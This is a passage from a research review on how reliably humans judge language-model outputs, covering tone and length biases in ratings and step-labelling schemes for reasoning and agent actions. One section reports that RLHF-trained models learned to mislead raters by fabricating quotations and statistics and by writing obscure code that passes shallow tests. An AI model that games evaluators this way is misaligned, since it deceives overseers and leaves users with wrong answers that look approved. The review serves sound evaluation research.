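In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

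Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. The weight of an error type is how far the score is expected to drop when that error is present. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and "inconsistency", which here means misrepresenting or changing information from the request, had much smaller weights. The researchers conclude that a single score is likely to hide factual errors and inconsistency.

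A heavy penalty for refusals is reasonable, since a refusal leaves the user without an answer. The small weight for factual errors is harder to interpret, because it depends on crowd workers having marked the right texts. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, a measure that can be high even for careless raters when errors are rare. Workers who marked 16% of texts at random would also reach 0.64, and pooling four such workers per text would leave about 7% of texts marked, close to the 6% in the study. The labels may therefore contain little information about which texts contained errors, in which case factual errors would get a small weight even if the second group cared strongly about them.

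The regression also can't show whether raters mark down bad grammar more than false claims, because only about 1% of the texts had language errors, too few to measure their effect.

#### Replies to the wrong prompt

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a text with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the swapped text below the one shown beside it more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it as less relevant, and did not mark it as more repetitive. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. Under the instructions, a correct but irrelevant reply should pass on factuality.

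Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a first impression of a text that affects every later answer. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Workers can check a summary most easily by comparing it with the article above it, and a summary of a different article fails that check. Under either explanation, workers who are asked about correctness separately may not judge it separately.

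The workers who filled in the error checklist also gave an overall score, and in almost every case their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's. The checklist probably drew their attention to errors they would otherwise have ignored. Some of the difference is to be expected, though, because in their group the same person made both judgements.

### The same tasks in a cautious or assertive tone

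In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, in simple language, or in complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves as a standard of comparison. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
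|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd workers marked factual errors about half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but only a tenth as often in assertive ones. Low pay per item may explain some of the misses. Workers received 60 pence for checking a pair of texts, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, they had less than three minutes to check both texts for seven kinds of error, even though they were instructed to look facts up.

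The inconsistency results matter more for contextual fit, because workers can find these errors by comparing the text with the request on the same screen. The crowd still missed most of them, and the gap was again widest for assertive texts. Tone made no significant difference to whether workers thought a text was relevant. A confident tone may therefore make a changed detail much harder to notice while having little effect on whether workers notice a change of subject.

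The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowd's. They are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each text. The drop in the crowd's figure from 7.1% to 2.2% is more certain, and nothing in the researchers' sample suggests that the assertive texts had fewer errors.

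How sure the text sounded affected how often the crowd marked factual errors, but whether its language was simple or complex made little difference. Ease of reading therefore doesn't explain these results well, since simple language should be easier to read and so seem truer.

#### Tone and quality

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because higher quality could make a reply seem more assertive, or a third property could raise both. Instructing models to be cautious also made some replies worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given this instruction wrote that it didn't know much about that but could explain regular gin, a reply that deserves a low score for its content.

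The wording of the question is also a problem. Raters answered "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because both ratings measure quality.

#### Rewording the same reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which kept the content fixed and changed only the tone. Researchers planted errors in some chains of reasoning about multimodal evidence (evidence in more than one medium, such as pictures and text), then reworded both the sound and the faulty chains to express more or less certainty. People detected fewer errors when the wording was confident. The effect was −0.49 in log-odds, enough to lower a detection rate of 50% to 38%. It was largest when the planted error was an omission, which readers can notice only if they work out what should have been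 there.

Confident wording didn't change how much people agreed with the reasoning or how much they said they trusted it. A researcher who asked only about trust would have concluded that tone was harmless. It is better to test whether raters can find the error.

Stating a model's confidence as a number can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom saw only a model's answer and others the answer with its stated confidence. Among those who saw only the answer, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, and average confidence in their own answers rose from 67% to 78%. Among those who also saw the stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and average confidence from 69% to 85%. Confidence therefore rose about 5 points more in the second group than in the first, and accuracy about 2 points more.

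Cautious wording does not solve the problem, however. In an experiment from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read a model's responses to false statements. Some responses rejected the statement outright, some did so indirectly, and some agreed with part of it first. Most of these forms did not reliably convey to readers that the statement was false. A rater could easily misread such a reply as agreeing with the user, and then mark a correct continuation as wrong or a wrong one as fitting.

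People may reveal that a claim is false by arguing for it half-heartedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares human and AI advisers who tried to persuade someone of a true or a false answer. True claims had the clearest advantage when the adviser was human, and human advisers did worst when arguing for false claims they didn't believe. A language model can argue equally fluently for either side. However, the models' messages were also about four times as long as the humans', so length as well as tone might explain the difference, and the experiment tested whole conversations rather than single replies.

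### When approval becomes the target

The effect of tone matters more if developers train models on the judgements of raters it misleads. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF made it more assertive.

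In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and generated an argument for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

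The researchers trained two models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements to train a programming model the same way. Raters in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

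The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the change.

| Task and source of reward | False positives before | False positives after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
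| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training in all three cases, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

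When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, false positives rose much less, so training as such did not cause the increase. On the reading task, the models trained this way tended to give unconvincing arguments, and raters often answered that they were unsure.

#### How the wrong answers won approval

On the reading task, the trained models often invented quotations or statistics, or picked out lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. They also defended the same answer throughout, whereas an untrained model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. People usually expect a logical continuation to be consistent, so a rater who checked only for consistency would have approved these arguments with good reason.

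After training, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, yet raters approved more of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit the simple hypothesis about fluency. Raters could often find the mistake in a readable program by looking, but for an unreadable one they had to rely on a few tests, which the program passed. In both tasks, training exploited whatever quick check raters used: whether an argument sounded well supported, or whether a program passed a handful of simple tests.

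#### Time and skill

Reading the 5,000-token passage at a normal speed takes about 15 minutes, far longer than the three minutes raters had, so they had to search for relevant lines and otherwise depend on the model's argument. They used the full three minutes for both versions. The answer key for the same questions came from people with no time limit, which suggests that more time would remove much of the problem. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their experiment shows that giving raters the source is not enough if they don't have time to read it.

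Programmers had more time to check, and spent an average of 558 seconds on each program after the model's training and 540 before. But only ten programmers took part, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). In both tasks, the researchers had already removed people who were careless or who agreed with the model blindly, so an ordinary crowd might do worse. Specialists might do better, especially at programming.

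The reading questions were also harder than usual, since the wrong option was the one earlier readers had chosen most often. A wrong answer can be persuasive even if its style is not. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people judged a model's answers to questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. With no explanation or sources shown, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, which the researchers attribute to their choice of questions. High false positive rates on hard questions are therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording, while the rise that Wen and colleagues found on the same questions is much better evidence.

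### Planted errors

Another approach is to write answers with known faults and see which faults raters penalize. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions contained factual errors, some had the spelling or grammar of a language learner, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100. The researchers corrected the texts by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

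The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics. They chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The table shows the results as *Elo ratings*, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, with ties counting as half a win.

| Version | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
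| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

Wu and Aji conclude that raters treat factual errors more leniently than bad grammar or brevity. In the crd's ratings, major factual errors and bad grammar differ by only 10 points, or an expected score of 51%. The experts clearly ranked ungrammatical answers above those with major factual errors. The conclusion holds better for brevity, since the crowd put short correct answers 55 points below long ones with major errors. But the rating criteria included level of detail, so raters had a reason to prefer longer answers.

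The crowd workers' main problem was that they barely distinguished between any of the versions. In their ratings, a correct answer had an expected score of only 59% against an answer of the same length with three major errors, compared with 83% in the experts' ratings. Some of these errors could be spotted without research. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Workers who approved such advice probably weren't misled by fluent writing, and may not have read the answer. The interface made them wait only 20 seconds before submitting, but most people need nearly a minute to read two 100-word answers.

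#### Asking three questions

Wu and Aji also had raters compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This barely helped crowd raters distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with major factual errors scored 955.

The experts were much better at judging accuracy, but factual errors apparently still lowered their ratings of language. When asked only about language, they gave answers with major factual errors 1010 points, close to the 992 for ungrammatical answers and well below the 1109 for correct ones. The experts made only 200 comparisons for the original question, about three for each pair of versions, so small differences in their ratings mean little. Still, choosing better raters seems to have helped more than splitting the question.

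#### What people look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written a text and to explain their judgements. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3.

Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave in 150 responses about GPT-3 and human texts. Form, such as spelling or tone, accounted for 47% of the reasons, and content for 25%. People also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. For example, some took a spelling mistake as a sign of a human, while others took it as a sign of a machine. The researchers infer that hurried raters judge form because it takes less careful reading.

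That is plausible, but participants were asked who wrote the text, not whether it made sense. Someone trying to identify machine-written text might reasonably start with style. The experiment shows what untrained people notice first, and is only indirect evidence of how they would judge contextual fit.

Brief training helped a little. Clark and colleagues tried written instructions, three practice texts with explanations, and three pairs of human and machine texts. The practice texts worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. Training with examples also made people pay more attention to content.

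### Style in millions of votes

Public voting sites have far more data than any laboratory, but nobody controls what the models write. Raters who compare replies side by side often favour the longer one, as they did with BlenderBot. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has therefore added style to the Bradley-Terry model that turns its votes into scores. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the model becomes

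logit P(A beats B) = θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *z* measures a difference in style between the two replies, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before normalisation. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for very little between replies of 500 and 520 (0.02). The other three features count headings, bold text and lists in the same way. The regression can separate length from the model because a model's replies vary in length. If a model wins more often when its reply is longer than its opponent's, γ absorbs the advantage and θ no longer includes it.

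Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised *z* is in standard deviations, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long replies tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from a preference for longer replies.

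Small effects on single votes can move a model a long way in a crowded ranking:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Adjusting the ranking for style does not necessarily make it fairer. A long reply to a mathematics question may win because it includes the working, and the adjustment takes away credit that the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls for randomised trials. The votes don't record whether the replies were correct, so they can't show that style misled anyone.

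Later data from another site show the same pattern. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the competing reply and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long replies, from first place to fourth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3, which often sent plain text, from ninth to fifth.

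Users on this site also preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate a wait with careful thought. But models that reason for longer may also give better answers to hard questions, which would produce the same correlation.

#### Tone as part of the request

Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, which a language model classified. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Adjusting for tone lowered Grok-3 in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7. These results are evidence about friendliness rather than confidence.

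Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these users had asked the model to make fun of them. A harsh reply to "Roast me" fits the context better than a polite one, so an adjustment that treats tone as irrelevant to quality will sometimes remove contextual fit from the score.

The effects of style also vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to ranking search systems without adjusting for style, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons made in the middle of ordinary conversations. It found that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies, and it now corrects for this too. Voters may prefer a reply that sounds like the earlier ones. That similarity can be part of contextual fit, but it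 is unrelated to whether the new reply follows from the user's last message.

### From whole answers to a single step

Nearly all this evidence concerns whole answers, and some of it should apply less to a single reply or reasoning step. Two one-line proof steps can't differ much in length or formatting. A short step also contains less to check. If an answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and a rater only has time to check two at random, they have a 20% chance of checking the false one. If a step makes a single claim, the same rater can check it properly.

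The effect of confident tone probably carries over better. The errors in *Critical or Compliant?* were in chains of reasoning, where words such as "clearly" and "therefore" can make a gap look like a valid inference. A single step can also depend on a detail from much earlier in the context, so a short continuation isn't always easy to check. The agent that opens a missing file for the second time is a simple case because the error message comes just before that action. If the message had appeared forty actions earlier, a confident note such as "Opening the verified file" might be enough for a rater to approve the action.

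Raters can judge fit quite well when the context is short. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used scenes in which someone comments on a performance, for example on the piano. Each scene gave the speaker's real opinion and their goal, such as being kind or informative. People and language models wrote short comments, and 156 evaluators compared them in pairs and chose one from each.

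The evaluators preferred the models' comments to the human ones 66% of the time. They may have preferred the polished wording, but the models' comments may also have suited the situation better. To test fit, Zhao and Hawkins paired two comments, both written by people or both by models, only one of which matched the speaker's goal. Evaluators picked the matching comment in 66% of the human pairs and 75% of the model pairs. When the comments differed in whether they matched the speaker's opinion, the figures were 71% and 76%. Evaluators were evidently using the context, even if they also liked polished wording.

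But both comments in these pairs came from similar writers, so the pairs didn't systematically make evaluators choose between good style and good fit. A direct test would vary style and fit independently. Researchers could take one reply that follows from the context and one that contradicts it, and write a smooth and a clumsy version of each that make the same claims. If raters approve 30% of the smooth contradictions and 10% of the clumsy ones, wording accounts for the difference. Repeating the test with a longer time limit, or with a separate question about correctness, would show how much each remedy reduces that difference.

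## Step labels for reasoning and for agents' actions

Raters have a firmer basis for judging a step in a proof than a chat reply, because the step either follows from the earlier lines or it doesn't, while a reply can fit its context more or less well. Two careful people may never agree on whether a condolence is comforting, but if they disagree on whether 5x = 6x − 14 gives x = 14, one of them has made a mistake, and they can find out which.

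Validity alone is a poor standard for a next step. Once a proof has established that *n*² is even, the line "so *n*² + 2 is even" is valid, but a model could keep adding such lines without getting closer to the result. Raters therefore usually judge whether a step is useful as well as valid. Validity is harder to define for an agent's actions, because opening a file is neither true nor false. Raters have to judge whether the action was reasonable given the information the agent had at the time.

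### Positive, neutral and negative steps in mathematics

PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset, is an early and influential example of step labelling. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* by having people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

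Under the labelling instructions, a step is *neutral* if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. It is *positive* if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is *negative*.

One of the problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution calls the numerator *x* and reaches 5x = 6x − 14. Here are four invented next steps:

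| Next step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "So x = 14." | positive | correct, and solves the problem |
| "So 6x − 14 = 5x." | neutral | correct, but only swaps the two sides |
| "So x = −14." | negative | wrong sign |
| "The 1,000th prime number is 7,919." | negative | true, but out of place and hard to check |

A negative label therefore doesn't always mean that a step is false, so the share of negative steps is not an error rate. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral steps differently, as ambiguous steps that may be subtly misleading or technically valid but poor suggestions. A misleading step could be neutral by that description but negative under the instructions.

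In the early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, raters judged several possible next steps at a time and could write their own if all of them were negative. Solutions often got stuck in long series of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. In the main phase, raters received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, they wanted a fair comparison with feedback on the final answer alone, which shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake but not where. Labelling up to the first mistake adds only its location. Second, it keeps the raters' effort similar, since anyone who checks a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Stopping there also spares raters from deciding how to label a step that follows correctly from a false one.

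Raters saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase, the researchers mostly selected solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Only about 13% ended correctly, so raters could soon learn to expect a mistake in nearly every solution. This probably made their labels more accurate, but the labels don't show how often people would notice a bad step when they had no reason to suspect one.

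Before the main phase, raters had to label 30 test problems and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. How strict this was depends on what counted as a match. About 74% of steps in the main phase were correct, so if every step counted equally, someone who approved everything might almost pass. The test would be much harder if raters had to find the steps the researchers had marked as wrong, which is closer to how Lightman and colleagues describe it.

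### Steps that documents support

When a model reasons from documents, raters need a rule about what it may add from its own knowledge. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) count a step as *faithful* if the given documents directly support or logically imply every claim it introduces. Their human-labelled test set has 2,044 steps in 437 reasoning chains by ten models. The questions are about Wikipedia passages or come from logic exams.

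In one example, the question asks for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The documents mention that Majstorović started at the club IF Brommapojkarna, and that a coach left this club for "Stockholm rival Hammarby IF". They also describe Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The model's first step makes four main claims:

| Claim | Do the documents support it? |
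|---|---|
| A coach moved from Brommapojkarna to Hammarby, in Stockholm | yes |
| Brommapojkarna is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm | no, though it is true |
| Malmö FF is based in Malmö | no, though it is true |
| The city is therefore Stockholm | the model relies on the claim about Bromma |

The step fails, even though its facts are true and the model then gives the expected answer, Arlanda. A rater who accepted any statement they knew to be correct would have passed it.

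The third step repeats that Brommapojkarna is based in Stockholm, and this time the label is "faithful". Perhaps the raters took "Stockholm rival" as enough support for the club's location. They may also have reasoned that the first step had already introduced the claim, in which case an unsupported claim counts against a chain only once.

Two pairs of raters labelled different parts of the test set, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error, such as contradicting a document or attaching a fact to the wrong person. Both values are high, especially given that Pham and colleagues had chosen chains on which model judges disagreed. But the raters could see the correct answer, and each pair first decided which chains were suitable for the task, which may have removed some of the most confusing ones.

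Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Some used outside knowledge, as in the airport example, and in others the model corrected itself. In one exam question, the principle is that it is fraud to sell something you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. A man called Wilton sells a bicycle with faulty brakes, knowing very little about its condition. The model's first step is that this fits the principle. Its second step is that Wilton may not have known about the brakes, and the model then picks the right option.

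The 49.5% doesn't apply to model reasoning in general, because it comes from chains that were hard to judge. Many of the questions were also multiple choice, so some right answers may have been lucky guesses. But raters may check steps less strictly when they see that a chain ends correctly, so the true share could be higher. In this set, anyone who approved every chain with a right answer would have missed about half of the faulty ones.

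### Steps that build on a mistake

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that searched for information, operated software or handled customers' requests. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and −1 if it is false or harmful. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as following a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing. The neutral label allows an agent to explore without being penalised, but repeating a failed action without a new strategy counts as harmful. An agent that tries to open a missing file could get 0 for the first attempt, but would get −1 for trying again in the same way.

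Once raters label a step −1, they also give −1 to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. This rule is meant to reduce ambiguity and avoid giving credit for work based on an error.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, take the opposite approach when scoring web agents. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The agent lost points for choosing the wrong person but not for the lookup. The three sets of rules would treat these two steps differently:

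| Rules | Choosing Timberlake | Looking up Timberlake's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, main phase | negative | no label |
| Fan and colleagues | −1 | −1 |
| Rosset and colleagues | loses points | full marks |

The lookup makes sense given the context, which includes the agent's own mistake, but doesn't bring the task closer to completion. A rater asked only whether the step is logical could reasonably answer either way. Instructions therefore have to specify whether raters should accept the agent's earlier conclusions or judge each step by the original task.

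Carrying errors forward also makes an agent's share of good steps depend on when it stops. Suppose two agents each take three good steps and then make the same mistake. One stops there, so 75% of its steps are good. The other takes six more steps that depend on the mistake, so its share falls to 30%, although both have failed. Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect in the smallest of their five models, which completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

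### Whether the procedure raised agreement

Two experts independently labelled each of Fan and colleagues' runs, then discussed and settled their differences. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The carry-forward rule may have raised their agreement.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of ten, and the last six steps clearly depend on it. With the rule, a rater's judgement of step 4 also determines the labels for those six steps. If two raters agree 90% of the time about step 4, they will agree on 90% of the seven labels on average. Without the rule, they have to judge the last six steps separately. If they agree on 80% of those, their agreement over all seven steps is about 81%.

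The rule therefore raises agreement when people find the original mistake easier to judge than the steps that follow. It lowers agreement when the original mistake is harder to judge, because one disagreement is then counted seven times. In both cases, the seven labels contain little more information than one, so a dataset of 8,509 labels contains less information than its size suggests.

Fan and colleagues had model judges choose the best of eight runs for each task, with and without the rule that errors carry forward. Dropping the rule raised the success rate from 49.1% to 52.8% with one judge, but lowered it from 64.2% to 50.9% and from 58.5% to 52.8% with two others. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, in which case the changes were two, seven and three tasks. This is weak evidence that the rule helps some models choose between runs. The study did not test whether the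 rule affects human agreement, which would require two groups of people to label the same runs, one with the rule and one without it.

It would also help to know how often raters agree on the first mistake in a run, since carrying errors forward can't affect that agreement. Gemini 3 Flash, using extended reasoning, matched the human labels on an average of 81.6% of steps, but matched them on the first mistake, or on there being none, in only 65.8% of runs. Agreement between raters may well be lower by this measure too.

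The overall agreement of 89.1% is also compatible with anything from good agreement on neutral steps to none. Only about 5% of the final labels were neutral, going by the published shares for each type of task. If each rater had used that label on 5% of steps but never on the same ones, they would have disagreed on about 10% of all steps, which is close to the 10.9% on which they did disagree.

#### Labels written by models

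The raters could also see labels from three language models and the official solutions. Fan and colleagues added these because raters in pilot studies had struggled to judge complicated runs consistently. They told raters to check every step for themselves. But if two people rely on the same suggestions when they are unsure, they will agree more often even if the suggestions are wrong.

Fan and colleagues reply that the final human labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which rules out wholesale copying. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the three models, matched the human labels on an average of 78.3% of steps without extended reasoning and 81.6% with it. This is stronger evidence, because if raters had relied heavily on the suggestions, the models that made them should have matched the final labels more often.

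Neither result rules out that the models' suggestions influenced raters on the steps where they were unsure, which may be a small share of the total. Fan and colleagues therefore had a separate group label 100 of the runs again without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement in the main study. Fan and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the suggestions mostly made the task easier and introduced little bias.

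That is plausible, but the two figures measure different kinds of agreement. The 89.1% is agreement between two individuals who saw the same suggestions, while the 84.06% is agreement between one group's labels and another group's settled labels. The five-point gap could come from the suggestions, from differences between the groups or partly from chance. It would be better to compare the 89.1% with how often two people agree when neither has seen the suggestions.

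### Ratings, pairs and separate questions

A label of +1, 0 or −1 combines several judgements about a step. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, separate four of them. Each turn of an agent's run gets a score from 0 to 1 for keeping to the goal, efficiency, use of the available information, and checking of results. Written examples describe five levels of each quality for every task. A language model normally does the scoring, and the four scores combine as

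turn score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information + 0.2 × checking)

In one run, an agent had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a bag for carrying fish. On its third turn it opened an irrelevant page and received ratings of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which gave a turn score of 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. On the next turn it found the right source and scored 0.738. The average score was 0.662 over all six turns and would have been 0.78 without the third.

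These scores show why a turn was poor, which a −1 does not. However, the formula penalises some faults far more than others. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nearly all of a turn's score, while one that never checks its results loses at most a fifth. Ordinary turns with nothing to check get 0.5 for checking by default, so part of their score isn't a judgement of the turn.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Fan et al., 2025) uses pairwise choice, with the judge picking the better response in each of about 1,100 pairs. The pairs cover perception, planning and safety, but only the planning pairs involve steps within a longer task.

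Pairwise choice is a natural format when an agent must choose between possible next actions. But both actions in a pair must start from the same situation, and once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file, it can't return to the earlier situation unless someone has saved a copy. As with chat replies, the choice doesn't show whether either action is acceptable.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask raters separate factual questions instead. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. For each step, raters say which subgoal the agent is working on and whether that subgoal is feasible. If it is, they also say whether the step makes progress on the subgoal and whether the step completes it. The answers distinguish an agent that clicked in the wrong place from one that was looking for a menu option that doesn't exist, which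 can't be done by someone who knows only that the step was bad.

Labelling in this detail is slow. Raters spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the project took more than 5,000 hours of work, or over four minutes per label. Wu and colleagues' format would also be demanding for human raters, because it has about 39 written examples per task. Human agreement was high in both studies, but the tasks, raters and questions differed, so the results don't show which format produces more reliable labels.

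### Process, outcome and usefulness

People seem to agree less about how well an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, at least two people judged each of 106 web runs as a whole. They judged the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process by whether the agent had worked well in the circumstances. An agent that did everything right until it reached a login page could pass on process but fail on outcome.

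Kappa between human raters was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process. They disagreed on the outcome of 22 runs and the process of 29, and a difference of seven runs could easily be due to chance. Raters also scored the process from 0 to 1. When the researchers counted scores of 0.8 or more as a pass, kappa was only 0.36, partly because scores of 0.75 and 0.85 then counted as a disagreement.

Wang and colleagues provide much more data, which covers single steps instead of whole runs. The table compares an annotator's labels with those of a reviewer who had not yet seen the annotator's labels, and then people's labels with those of the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge identifies each possible answer and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

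| Question about a step | Two people, kappa | Two people, macro-F1 | Model and people, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Human raters agreed less on progress than on completion, which fits the difference between process and outcome. They agreed least on feasibility. When an agent searches a program's menus for an option, a rater may not know whether the option is missing or in an unopened submenu. Progress can also be unclear. If an agent adds a feature but introduces a bug, one rater can reasonably say it made progress and another that it didn't.

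Model judges had much more trouble with the same two questions. GPT-5.6 Sol called a subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 15.3% for people. Reasoning widened this gap, since the same model answered "infeasible" 9.7% of the time with reasoning switched off.

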